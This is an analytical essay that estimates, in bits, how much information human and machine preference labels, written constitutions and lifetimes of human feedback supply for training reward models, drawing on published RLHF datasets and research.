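Learning curves provide evidence about which kind of growth applies to real labels. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) measures a learner's error as the gap between its predictions and those of a predictor that knows the true parameters. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* shows that, for the best possible learner, this error averaged over the data equals the total information in the data divided by the number of observations. This learner's error on the next label is the number of bits that label will add, so the learning curve flattens as labels become redundant.

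Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. Doubling the data helped most on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7%. On all four datasets, larger models gained less from each doubling. The paper also cites an earlier summarization project that gained about 1.1% per doubling up to 65,000 comparisons, and work by Meta in which accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million.

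A steady gain from every doubling doesn't fit the logarithmic law with a fixed number of parameters, d. Under that law, the excess error after n labels is about 0.72d/n bits, so each doubling should gain half as much as the one before. If accuracy is near 72%, a gain of 1.1 percentage points lowers the error by about 0.015 bits. To produce that gain in one doubling, d would have to be about 4% of the starting number of labels, which is about 40 parameters for the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 labels and about 1,350 for the doubling from 32,500 to 65,000.

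This estimate is rough because it assumes that the reward model is the best possible learner and is equally confident on every pair. Still, a long tail of finer preferences would make the apparent d grow with the dataset, though inefficient training could do the same.

More labels of the same kind can improve predictions on the dataset they came from without helping elsewhere. Shen and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, and for most datasets and tasks, adding data brought no improvement. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

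#### What happens when labels are flipped

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random before training. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and the paper describes the datasets as "extremely noise invariant".

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If peak accuracy were 70%, a model that guessed at random would keep 71% of it, and a model that kept 79% would be right on only 55% of pairs.

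The loss of accuracy is about what one would expect if the labels are redundant. If the original error rate was 0.161, flipping 30% of labels raises it to 0.364 and lowers the capacity of each label from 0.36 bits to 0.05. This is roughly like keeping one label in seven, or halving the dataset 2.8 times. If each halving lowers accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, the total loss should be about 3 to 14 points. From a peak accuracy of 70%, the measured losses would be 3 to 15 points. The reward models can lose most of the information in their labels and still predict fairly well because much of that information was redundant.

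Flipping labels also moved the predicted probabilities towards 50% but mostly preserved the order of the answers. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy shrank from 0.183 to 0.086. Because the models trained on the original labels were less well calibrated, their predicted probabilities would be an unreliable guide to how much information a new label adds.

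#### Similar answers and related answers

Shen and colleagues also tried to identify informative pairs by measuring how similar the two answers were. They trained reward models on only dissimilar pairs and compared them with models trained on the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Two answers can differ greatly in wording even when the reward model already predicts correctly which one people prefer.

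*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents answers as a network. Links join answers that annotators have compared or that the pretrained model already treats as related. The reward model's uncertainty about two answers depends on the chain of links between them.

In their analysis, the speed of learning depends on how diverse the task is. For very diverse tasks, their bound on the uncertainty falls roughly as a power of n, the number of comparisons. For less diverse tasks, where pretraining has already linked most of the answers, it falls only as a power of log n. If it fell in proportion to 1/log n, halving the bound reached after 10,000 comparisons would take 100 million comparisons in total.

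Qiu and colleagues then changed which answers were compared while keeping the number of comparisons at about 20,000. They generated answers that branch from shared openings, so two answers might be identical up to the third sentence, instead of generating each answer separately. Language models trained with the resulting reward models won an average of 65% of comparisons against models trained the usual way across three tasks. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how much the change would help with human labels.

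### When near-duplicates change the result

Redundant comparisons waste labels, and they can also change which answer the reward model ranks first. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows how this happens when annotators have different preferences. If a dataset compares every pair of answers equally often, the standard method ranks the answers by their average win rate against all the others. Adding a near-copy of one answer gives the other answers extra wins or losses, which can change their ranking.

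Suppose 70% of annotators rank three answers A-B-C and 30% rank them B-C-A. A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 70% with C, for an average of 70%. B wins 30% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 65%. The reward model ranks A first.

If the dataset also contains a near-copy of C, A's average stays at 70%, but B's rises to 77% because B beats both versions of C every time. B now ranks first, although no annotator's preferences have changed and C is nobody's favourite.

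Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving more weight to unusual answers. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Adding a near-copy of an answer splits that answer's weight between the two and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. They prove that near-copies can't greatly change the rewards fitted with these weights, provided the dataset reflects the population's true choice rates.

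Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the problem with descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator who placed different weights on food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions about art came first after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave about the same rewards on both datasets. The researchers built the example to expose the problem, and they caution that it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

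### Choosing comparisons by expected information

A developer can avoid much of this redundancy by labeling whichever pair has the largest expected information gain, which is h(p) − h(e) if all pairs are equally hard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the developer can also choose the annotator. A more accurate annotator supplies more information about the same pair.

When a reward model gives one score per answer, the scores don't distinguish whether a predicted 50–50 split comes from the model's uncertainty or the annotators'. One solution is to train many slightly different reward models, called an ensemble, on the same labels. A label is most informative on pairs where the models make confident but opposite predictions.

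In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Gemma wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to one large reward model, predicted the outcome of every possible comparison between the answers. The system then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most.

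In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Among the sixteen answers, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

The researchers compared this method with standard training, in which the developer collects all the labels on answers from the original model before training. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched standard training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

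A two-way label carries at most one bit, so reaching that level of performance with 20,000 labels took at most 20,000 bits of feedback. That is 0.1 bits for each of the 200,000 labels in the standard dataset. Those labels may have carried more information about preferences, but any extra didn't improve the results.

The tenfold saving comes only partly from choosing better pairs. The new method also updated Gemma after every 64 labels, so later comparisons used answers from an improved model. Such frequent updates had previously made performance collapse, but a small change to the training signal prevented this. The researchers credit both the frequent updates and the choice of pairs with large gains.

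The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave each answer one score and chose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. The labels therefore didn't include disagreements caused by different preferences, or errors caused by fatigue or by overlooking flaws that affected the score. The same simulator also judged the final results. The saving with real annotators could be quite different.

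Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion labels under standard training. To get this projection, they fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both curves. Their training set had 200,000 prompts with one comparison each, so the projection for standard training extends to 5,000 times as many labels as the set contained.

The logarithmic law is a reason to doubt that selection alone could produce such a growing advantage. With a fixed number of parameters, choosing pairs that are ten times as informative about the weights is equivalent to having ten times as many labels, so the advantage stays at a factor of ten as the dataset grows. For d = 1,000, those more informative pairs add about 1,700 bits. An advantage that grew from a factor of 10 to 1,000 would need another source. Continual updating is a plausible one, because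 standard training keeps collecting labels on the original model's answers, which become less relevant as the trained model improves.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing which comparisons to label and proves an upper limit on how many labels the rule needs for a given problem. The main term of that limit is close to the lowest any method could achieve, up to a constant that depends on how lopsided people's choices can be. The guarantee applies when labels follow a logistic model, as the simulated labels in the Gemma experiment did.

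Choosing many pairs at once can bring the redundancy back. If a developer scores each pair separately and sends the top 1,000 to annotators, the list may include many versions of the same question. A label on any one of them would carry 0.36 bits alone, but a second label on the same question adds only 0.2. Asghari and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing only one pair per prompt and updating the ensemble after each batch of 64.

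### What selection cannot repair

Choosing better pairs reduces redundancy but doesn't make annotators more accurate. At an error rate of e, even the most informative pair supplies at most 1 − h(e) bits about which answer is better. If annotators overlook invented statistics, a method that keeps selecting pairs containing them will collect more labels that don't account for them.

An ensemble also can't detect a problem that none of its members detect. The 100 networks in the Gemma experiment share one large model and differ only in the small networks attached to it. If the shared model represents a sound argument and a subtly flawed one in the same way, every member gives both arguments the same score. The predictions then don't vary, so the system treats the comparison as worthless. The candidates are also limited to the answers the language model wrote, so a flaw that appears in none of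 them can't appear in a comparison.

When annotators have different preferences, even unlimited labels may not reveal the average reward. Procaccia and colleagues prove this for two annotators comparing two answers, where the developer doesn't know who gave each label. Suppose 60% of the labels favour answer A. Both annotators might prefer A slightly, each with a reward gap of 0.4. Or one might prefer A with a gap of 10 while the other prefers B with a gap of 1.4, which makes the average gap 4.3 in favour of A. Both cases produce the same 60%, so collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that percentage more precise. A developer who recorded which annotator gave each label could tell the two cases apart.

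Selection can even worsen the distortion that near-copies cause. In the example with answers A, B and C, B overtook A because the dataset contained more comparisons with answers like C. If a selection method scores such comparisons as informative, it will select more of them, and a single reward function fitted to the pooled labels may then rank B first. The developer would need to correct for how the method chose the pairs, or model the two groups of annotators separately.

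## Totals in actual preference datasets

The total information in a dataset is the number of labels times the bits per label, before any discount for repetition. For a choice between two answers, agreement rates of 63% to 73% correspond to 0.20 to 0.46 bits per label. Most developers don't publish an agreement rate for their training data, so the totals depend on how well this range, borrowed from elsewhere, fits that data.

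### Choosing an agreement rate

Anthropic's crowdworkers are at the low end of the range, and OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors are at the high end. Two other projects found similar rates. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's labelers agreed on 72% of comparisons between summaries. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

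Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also produces more information than asking for one overall preference. If all pairs are equally hard, the overall label carries 0.18 bits, the helpfulness label 0.29 and the safety label 0.25. If the answers to the two separate questions are also unrelated, those two labels together carry 0.54 bits, about three times as much as the overall label.

The top of the range, 0.46 bits, applies if every pair is either perfectly clear or a coin toss and the developer knows which. In OpenAI's summarization data, replacing one labeler's choice with the majority choice of three raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote wouldn't help if the pairs were all clear or coin tosses, because the majority of three coin tosses is no better than one toss. If all pairs were equally hard, and labelers and researchers erred equally often,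 agreement should rise to 78%, which is close to the measured result. For 73% agreement, the equal-difficulty figure of 0.36 bits is therefore probably a better central estimate than 0.46, although this evidence comes from a single project on summaries.

### The datasets of 2022

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Splitting these rankings into pairs gives 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many answers each ranking contained. The rankings can carry at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits, because the results of many comparisons follow from others. With realistic noise, the estimate falls to 33,000 to 130,000 bits.

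OpenAI ran into this overlap when training a reward model, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The model overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Keeping the pairs from each ranking together prevented the overfitting and improved accuracy on new data.

Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons in three rounds. The first 86,000 used answers from its original model, the next 54,000 mostly used answers selected by an early reward model, and the last 22,000 used answers from models already trained on human feedback. At 0.20 to 0.46 bits each, the comparisons carry 32,000 to 75,000 bits, or 4 to 9 kilobytes. Anthropic measured 63% agreement, which suggests the lower figure.

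About 44,000 of these labels record which answer was more harmful, since the crowdworkers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. They can be reversed to show which answer was less harmful without losing information. The small number of crowdworkers is a more serious limit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that at one stage roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. Even error-free labels from so small a group would provide little information about how preferences vary across a population.

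### Llama 2 worked in full

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the language model of that name, reports 1,418,091 comparisons by human annotators, collected in 14 weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers, and said how much better it was.

At one bit per choice, the labels would fill 177 kilobytes. The annotators judged more than a billion tokens of dialogue to produce them, counting text that several comparisons share. The next step is to subtract error:

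| Assumption about annotators | Bits per label | Total bits | Kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% agreement, all pairs equally hard | 0.20 | 284,000 | 35 |
| 73% agreement, all pairs equally hard | 0.36 | 511,000 | 64 |
| 73% agreement, pairs either clear or coin tosses, and the developer knows which | 0.46 | 652,000 | 82 |

Meta didn't report an agreement rate for these labels. In a separate evaluation, three annotators compared answers on a seven-point scale, and Meta used Gwet's AC2 to measure their agreement. This statistic corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, but these values don't convert directly into agreement rates on two-way choices.

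The timing of the labels also suggests that the true total is near the bottom of the table or below it. As Llama 2 improved, annotators found its answers harder to tell apart, and the share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. The batches also grew, so the last four contain 55% of all the labels.

Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 63.2% of labels on new helpfulness comparisons. If annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time and every comparison were equally hard, a perfect reward model would have matched 84%. Meta's model was 80.7% accurate on pairs where annotators called one answer "significantly better" and 54.7% accurate where they were unsure, so the many close pairs lowered its average, as did any weakness in the model.

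That accuracy also gives a rough minimum. If each answer is equally likely to win, a prediction that is right 63.2% of the time shares at least 0.05 bits with the label. Over the whole dataset, that comes to about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, of information on what the annotators consistently favoured. They may have favoured some things by mistake, such as confident wording. The minimum may be slightly too high because Meta tested on 1,000 examples from each batch, which gives the small early batches more weight than they have in the dataset.

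The two-way count leaves out some of what annotators recorded. They also stated how strongly they preferred an answer, and training the reward model to score answers further apart when the preference was stronger raised its accuracy on helpfulness from 62.5% to 63.0%. In the safety data, annotators also marked whether both answers were safe (47% of cases), both were unsafe (35%), or only the preferred one was safe (18%). This extra label has an entropy of 1.49 bits, while the choice itself can carry at most 1 bit. With the label used in training, the safety model caught 90.4% of unsafe answers, up from 73.0%.

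Meta also collected 27,540 written examples before switching its focus to comparisons. At the earlier estimate of 3 to 11 bits per written summary, they would contain 83,000 to 303,000 bits about values. This range overstates their information relative to the choices, because writers following the same guidelines would repeatedly show the same preferences.

### Public datasets since 2025

Lambert calls NVIDIA's HelpSteer series the largest recent release of human preference data for language models. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs with three retained labels each, from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. If all pairs are equally hard, the three labels on a pair carry 0.46 bits in total at 63% agreement and 0.71 bits at 73%, so the dataset would contain 19,000 to 29,000 bits about which answers are better. NVIDIA required degrees or work experience for some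 subjects, so its annotators may have made fewer errors than assumed here. If they made no errors, the total would be 40,476 bits, one per pair.

NVIDIA's annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, but part of that extra information may reflect which vendor employed them. Overall preferences clustered around "better" in the data from one vendor, Scale AI, and around no difference in the data from another, Translated. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators to use the scale differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier and the answers more alike.

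The dataset has about a thirty-fifth as many pairs as Meta's, yet the reward models trained on it were strong. The best one that assigns scores reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, about 10 percentage points above the previous record. That model was built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been fine-tuned, so the new labels supplied only part of its information about preferences.

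Filtering out disagreement, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't always help. In OpenAI's summarization project, most attempts to filter the data made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and excluding the workers who agreed least with others didn't help. This fits the information calculation, in which a noisy label carries little information but not a negative amount.

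Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, released about 140,000 votes in 2025. Its voters are visitors who write their own prompts and receive no training or shared standard for judging. At the same assumed agreement rates, the votes would carry 28,000 to 64,000 bits. This estimate is rougher than the others because visitors can also declare a tie.

Two much larger datasets appeared in the same year. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human supervision with language-model judges to produce 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. WorldPM, from Alibaba's Qwen team, used about 15 million pairs built from public forums.

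The table lists all seven datasets. Gross bits count one bit per two-way choice, except for InstructGPT, where they are the maximum the rankings could carry. The last column is calculated from 0.20 to 0.46 bits for each single choice and the estimates above for rankings and repeated labels.

| Dataset | Year | Number of labels | Who labelled | Format | Gross bits | Bits after error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
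| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 rankings | About 40 contractors | Ranking of 4–9 answers | 150,000–610,000 | 33,000–130,000 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | 162,000 | Crowdworkers | Two-way choice | 162,000 | 32,000–75,000 |
| Llama 2, Meta's own data | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Vendors' annotators | Choice with four strengths | 1.42 million | 284,000–652,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 121,000 on 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 annotators | Choice with three strengths | 121,000 | 19,000–29,000 |
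| Arena release | 2025 | About 140,000 | Website visitors | Choice, with ties | 140,000 | 28,000–64,000 |
| WorldPM | 2025 | About 15 million | Forum users | Pairs built from votes | 15 million | Formula doesn't apply |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, curated part | 2025 | 26 million | People and language models | Two-way choice | 26 million | Depends on the human input |

### Labels written by a model

The curated Skywork data contain about 18 times as many pairs as Meta's, but the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much human information they hold. By the data-processing inequality, a judge model's labels can't contain more information about people's values than the judge got from its training data, its instructions and the human examples in its prompt.

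Measuring information by program length leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a judge uses a 1,000-word rubric of about 6,000 characters. Ordinary English contains roughly one bit per character, so the rubric contains about 6,000 bits. A short program could regenerate all 26 million labels from the judge, the rubric and the pairs of answers. The labels therefore contain at most about 6,000 bits about the rubric writers' values beyond what the judge had already learned. If the judge chooses partly at random, the labels take more bits to describe, but the extra bits contain no information about anyone's values.

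Human labels can be part of the input too. If people labelled 20,000 pairs and machine judges used those labels to annotate millions more, the human labels would supply about 7,200 bits, at 0.36 bits each. Adding another million machine labels wouldn't change that figure.

Machine labels can still be very useful, because the judge may have information that the reward model lacks. The Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks. Some of the judge's information may have come from human feedback. GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, labelled two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. A reward model trained on those datasets therefore learns indirectly from some of OpenAI's human feedback. Adding the bits in UltraFeedback to the bits in OpenAI's own labels would count that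 feedback twice.

The labels also contain the judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 chooses the right answer in only 86.0% of RewardBench comparisons and tends to favour its own answers. A million labels from one judge repeat such a bias in every relevant pair, whereas independent human errors partly cancel out.

### Votes from forums

To turn forum votes into preference pairs, a developer takes two replies to the same question and treats the one with more votes as preferred. The votes come from people, but nobody had to compare the two replies, and voters may have read only one of them. An early reply also has longer to collect votes, and a joke can outscore a correct explanation. In Xing's model, this kind of advantage belongs in the default η, not in the reward gap.

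Unlike a single annotator's choice, a vote total pools many people's reactions, which could make it a very reliable measure of what a forum's users approve of. But the formula that converts agreement into bits assumes that two annotators independently judge the same pair, so it can't give the number of bits that 15 million forum pairs carry about considered preferences.

Meta's tests show that a reward model trained on one kind of preference can predict another kind poorly. SteamSHP-XL, an open reward model trained on Reddit votes and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, predicted 75.7% of preferences in a Reddit dataset but only 52.8% of Meta's helpfulness labels. On Anthropic's harmlessness labels it scored 34.2%, worse than guessing, probably because annotators reject the answer that helps most with a dangerous request.

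Developers use forum data anyway, often to train a reward model before the more expensive labels arrive. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with up-votes as a signal of preference. Llama 2's full collection had about 2.9 million comparisons, including 1,038,480 from StackExchange and 74,882 from Reddit. Meta saw no sign that the outside data harmed its reward models and kept it in the mixture, partly in the hope that it would help the models generalize. Multiplying all 2.9 million by 0.36 bits would give over a million bits, but more than a third of that total would come from forum votes.

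### Totals that developers keep private

Frontier laboratories don't publish current totals. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that Meta reported 10 million samples for Llama 3, covering both fine-tuning and preference modelling, without further details. If all 10 million were two-way human labels, they would carry 2.0 to 4.6 million bits, or 250 to 575 kilobytes. Some were certainly not such labels, so this range only indicates the scale.

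Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The mix of human and machine labels behind the latest models is also unknown. Shen and colleagues found that technical reports stress the quality of preference data but give little or no detail about it.

Commercial products could supply far more labels than contractors do. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A service that collected a million choices a day would pass Meta's gross total in two days. Companies rarely say whether they use such choices for training or only to compare models. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model, so a published purchase total could overstate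 how much data was used to train one.

### The bits in a written constitution

Developers can also write down the values they want in a model constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave and which considerations should take priority. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is roughly 23,000 words long, or about 138,000 characters at six characters per word, including spaces.

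In 1951, Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from their guesses that printed English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At those rates, the constitution contains 83,000 to 179,000 bits. At one bit per character, it contains 138,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes.

At 0.36 bits per label, 138,000 bits equal about 383,000 preference labels, compared with 690,000 at 0.20 bits and 300,000 at 0.46. By this measure, the constitution could hold about two to four times as much information as Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and between a fifth and a half as much as Meta's labels for Llama 2.

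This too is an upper limit. As with a written demonstration, many of the bits concern wording and background, not values. A pretrained language model would already predict much of the content, such as a rule against helping to build weapons. If a tenth of the bits concerned values the model couldn't predict, the constitution would supply about 14,000 bits, as many as some 38,000 labels.

One sentence that puts safety ahead of helpfulness can settle many cases, including ones no annotator has seen, as long as the model has already learned what both words mean. But comparisons can measure how much accuracy to give up for a warmer tone, which a sentence such as "be accurate and friendly" doesn't specify.

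The bits in labels and in written principles can't simply be added together, because annotators work from written instructions. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes the pages of guidance that OpenAI gave InstructGPT labelers on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When a labeler follows a rule in that guidance, the label repeats information that the document already contains. Most companies keep such instructions private, so outsiders can't work out how much of a dataset comes from the annotators' own judgement and how much from their instructions.

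## A human lifetime of feedback

Preference datasets combine the work of many annotators. The amount of feedback one person could give limits what a developer could learn from that person. A separate question is how much feedback a child receives, which is relevant to how people develop values.

### A working life of comparisons

An annotator who makes one comparison a minute for 2,000 hours a year produces 120,000 labels a year, or 4.8 million in 40 years. At 0.20 to 0.46 bits each, the 4.8 million labels carry about 1.0 to 2.2 million bits, or 120 to 276 kilobytes. Meta's 1.4 million labels for Llama 2 would take this annotator about 12 years.

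One comparison a minute is a fast pace. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), so a minute is only long enough to read two answers of about 120 words each. CH-Wang and colleagues measured 419 seconds per choice for long answers. At that pace, the same 80,000 hours would produce about 690,000 labels, carrying 140,000 to 320,000 bits.

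The range of 0.20 to 0.46 bits counts disagreement between annotators as error. A developer who wants only this one person's values could get up to one bit from each label, or 4.8 million bits over 40 years, if the person never makes a mistake and their values don't change in that time.

Repetition among the labels lowers the total. If 1,000 parameters described the person's values, the earlier bound for logistic labels would limit all 4.8 million labels to about 5,800 bits combined. With 100,000 parameters, the limit would be about 257,000 bits.

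The annotator could instead spend those 40 years writing summaries. At 4 minutes each, that would produce 1.2 million summaries. If each carried 3 to 11 bits about values, the total would be 3.6 to 13 million bits, before subtracting any repeated information.

### A ceiling on any kind of expression

People also express their values by talking, arguing, and choosing how to spend their time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that all human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. They give a person a task, count the bits needed to specify what the person did, and divide by the time taken. Only differences that matter to the task count. Pressing a different key changes the typed text, but holding the same key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't, so they treat the timing as noise.

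A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English carries about 1 bit per character, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

Slow fingers don't explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's Cube and then solve it from memory, which separates the time spent on perception from most of the time spent on movement. Top competitors spend about as long inspecting the cube as solving it. The table shows this and some other results that Zheng and Meister collected.

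| Activity | How they count the information | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | Information in the choice, divided by reaction time | About 5 |
| Copy typing in English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
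| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | Information per syllable times syllables per second | 39 |

Seventy years of 16-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds. At 10 bits per second, a person could express about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits (1.8 gigabytes) in that time, roughly 7,000 to 15,000 times as much as in the working life of comparisons. The annotator uses less than a thousandth of the available rate because they spend most of each minute reading.

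Only a small part of those 15 billion bits could concern the person's values. The typist's 10 bits per second, for example, come from the manuscript and reveal almost nothing about the typist. Several of the other rates are based on champions working for seconds or minutes, and nobody could keep up that pace for 70 years.

#### How firm the rate is

The estimate of 39 bits per second for speech is almost four times the headline estimate, but Zheng and Meister point out that it includes much of the redundancy of language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives the same 39 bits per second for speech sounds but only about 13 for words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives 3 to 4 bits per second for the general-purpose mental processing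 that comes after the senses. Over 1.5 billion seconds, rates from 3 to 39 bits per second give between 4 and 57 billion bits.

Zheng and Meister also answer people who feel that their minds must work faster. One objection is based on an artist who can draw a whole city after a helicopter ride. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

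Another objection is that people absorb a great deal unconsciously. In reply, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, learning that stripes span 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only about 2 bits (log₂ 4.5). So a large change in the brain can require little information, though unconscious learning of other things could still be faster.

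The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk, or recover from a stumble. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". According to Xie and Alanwar, he and Pruszynski argue in a published comment that controlling movement carries most of a person's information.

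Corrections of balance carry little information about anyone's values, so this objection hardly affects deliberate feedback. But people also reveal preferences without meaning to, by wincing or hesitating. Xie and Alanwar note that the figure of 39 bits per second for speech does not include emotion and tone of voice. The 15 billion bits limit only what a person can deliberately express, so an observer might learn more about the person than that.

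Technology might also change the rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies on tasks with a fixed interface. Zheng and Meister think the limit lies in cognition, so they predict that a person with a brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second.

### Approval and disapproval in childhood

Children receive feedback long before they can give a considered opinion. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month, from when a child was 7 to 9 months old until age three. *The Early Catastrophe* (2003), an article in a magazine of the American Federation of Teachers, describes the results. Among other things, Hart and Risley counted affirmatives (words of encouragement) and prohibitions.

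Hart and Risley assumed 100 waking hours a week, or 5,200 a year, and extended their hourly averages to the first four years of life. The table totals affirmatives and prohibitions the same way.

| Families | Affirmatives per hour | Prohibitions per hour | Both, over four years | Words heard, over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 professional | 32 | 5 | 770,000 | 45 million |
| 23 working-class | 12 | 7 | 395,000 | 26 million |
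| 6 on welfare | 5 | 11 | 333,000 | 13 million |

These reactions carry at most 1 bit each, for a maximum of 333,000 to 770,000 bits (42 to 96 kilobytes). Even the children who received the most feedback got only about half as many reactions as Meta collected labels for Llama 2. If the highest rate continued until age 18, a child would have received about 3.5 million reactions by then.

The true information is probably lower, partly because some reactions are easy to predict. In professional families, 86% of reactions were affirmative, so the entropy of a reaction's sign (positive or negative) was only 0.57 bits, compared with 0.95 in working-class families and 0.90 in families on welfare. Multiplying the number of reactions by these values gives about 440,000 bits for children in professional families, 375,000 for those in working-class families, and 298,000 for those in families on welfare.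 Children in professional families received 2.3 times as many reactions as those in families on welfare, but at most 1.5 times as much information from the signs of those reactions.

Many reactions also repeat earlier ones, such as the hundredth warning about a hot stove. Others have nothing to do with values, such as a parent saying "good" when a child names a colour correctly.

The limit of 1 bit per reaction leaves out a parent's silence, which can also be informative. Suppose a child in a professional family does something new every ten seconds, and a parent can approve, disapprove, or not react. The entropy is then about 0.54 bits per action, or 4 million bits over four years. This limit is generous, since parents often say nothing because they are busy.

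Hart and Risley's sample is small and uneven. All six families on welfare were African American, compared with one of the 13 professional families, so the study can't separate the effects of income from other differences between the groups. The researchers recruited some of the first families through personal contacts, and when they used birth announcements they favoured families who owned a home and had a telephone. The recordings covered about 0.2% of each child's waking time. Parents who knew they were being recorded may also have praised more or scolded less than usual.

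Hart and Risley call the four-year totals a first approximation, but they doubt that their estimates of words heard are wrong by a factor of ten. The feedback counts are useful here only for their rough size and are too weak to support precise claims about differences between social classes.

### How much a person remembers

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information a person holds in long-term memory. He tested how much people retained after reading text or looking at pictures, rather than counting brain cells, and converted the amount into bits per second of study. The online essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* summarises his results.

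Landauer's subjects read 180 words a minute, and he estimated that they retained 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits per second. A five-character word at 1 bit per character carries 5 bits, so they retained less than a tenth of the information in the text. For pictures, the rate was 2.3 bits per second. Multiplying these rates by the waking seconds in 70 years gives 1.8 billion bits for reading and 3.4 billion for pictures.

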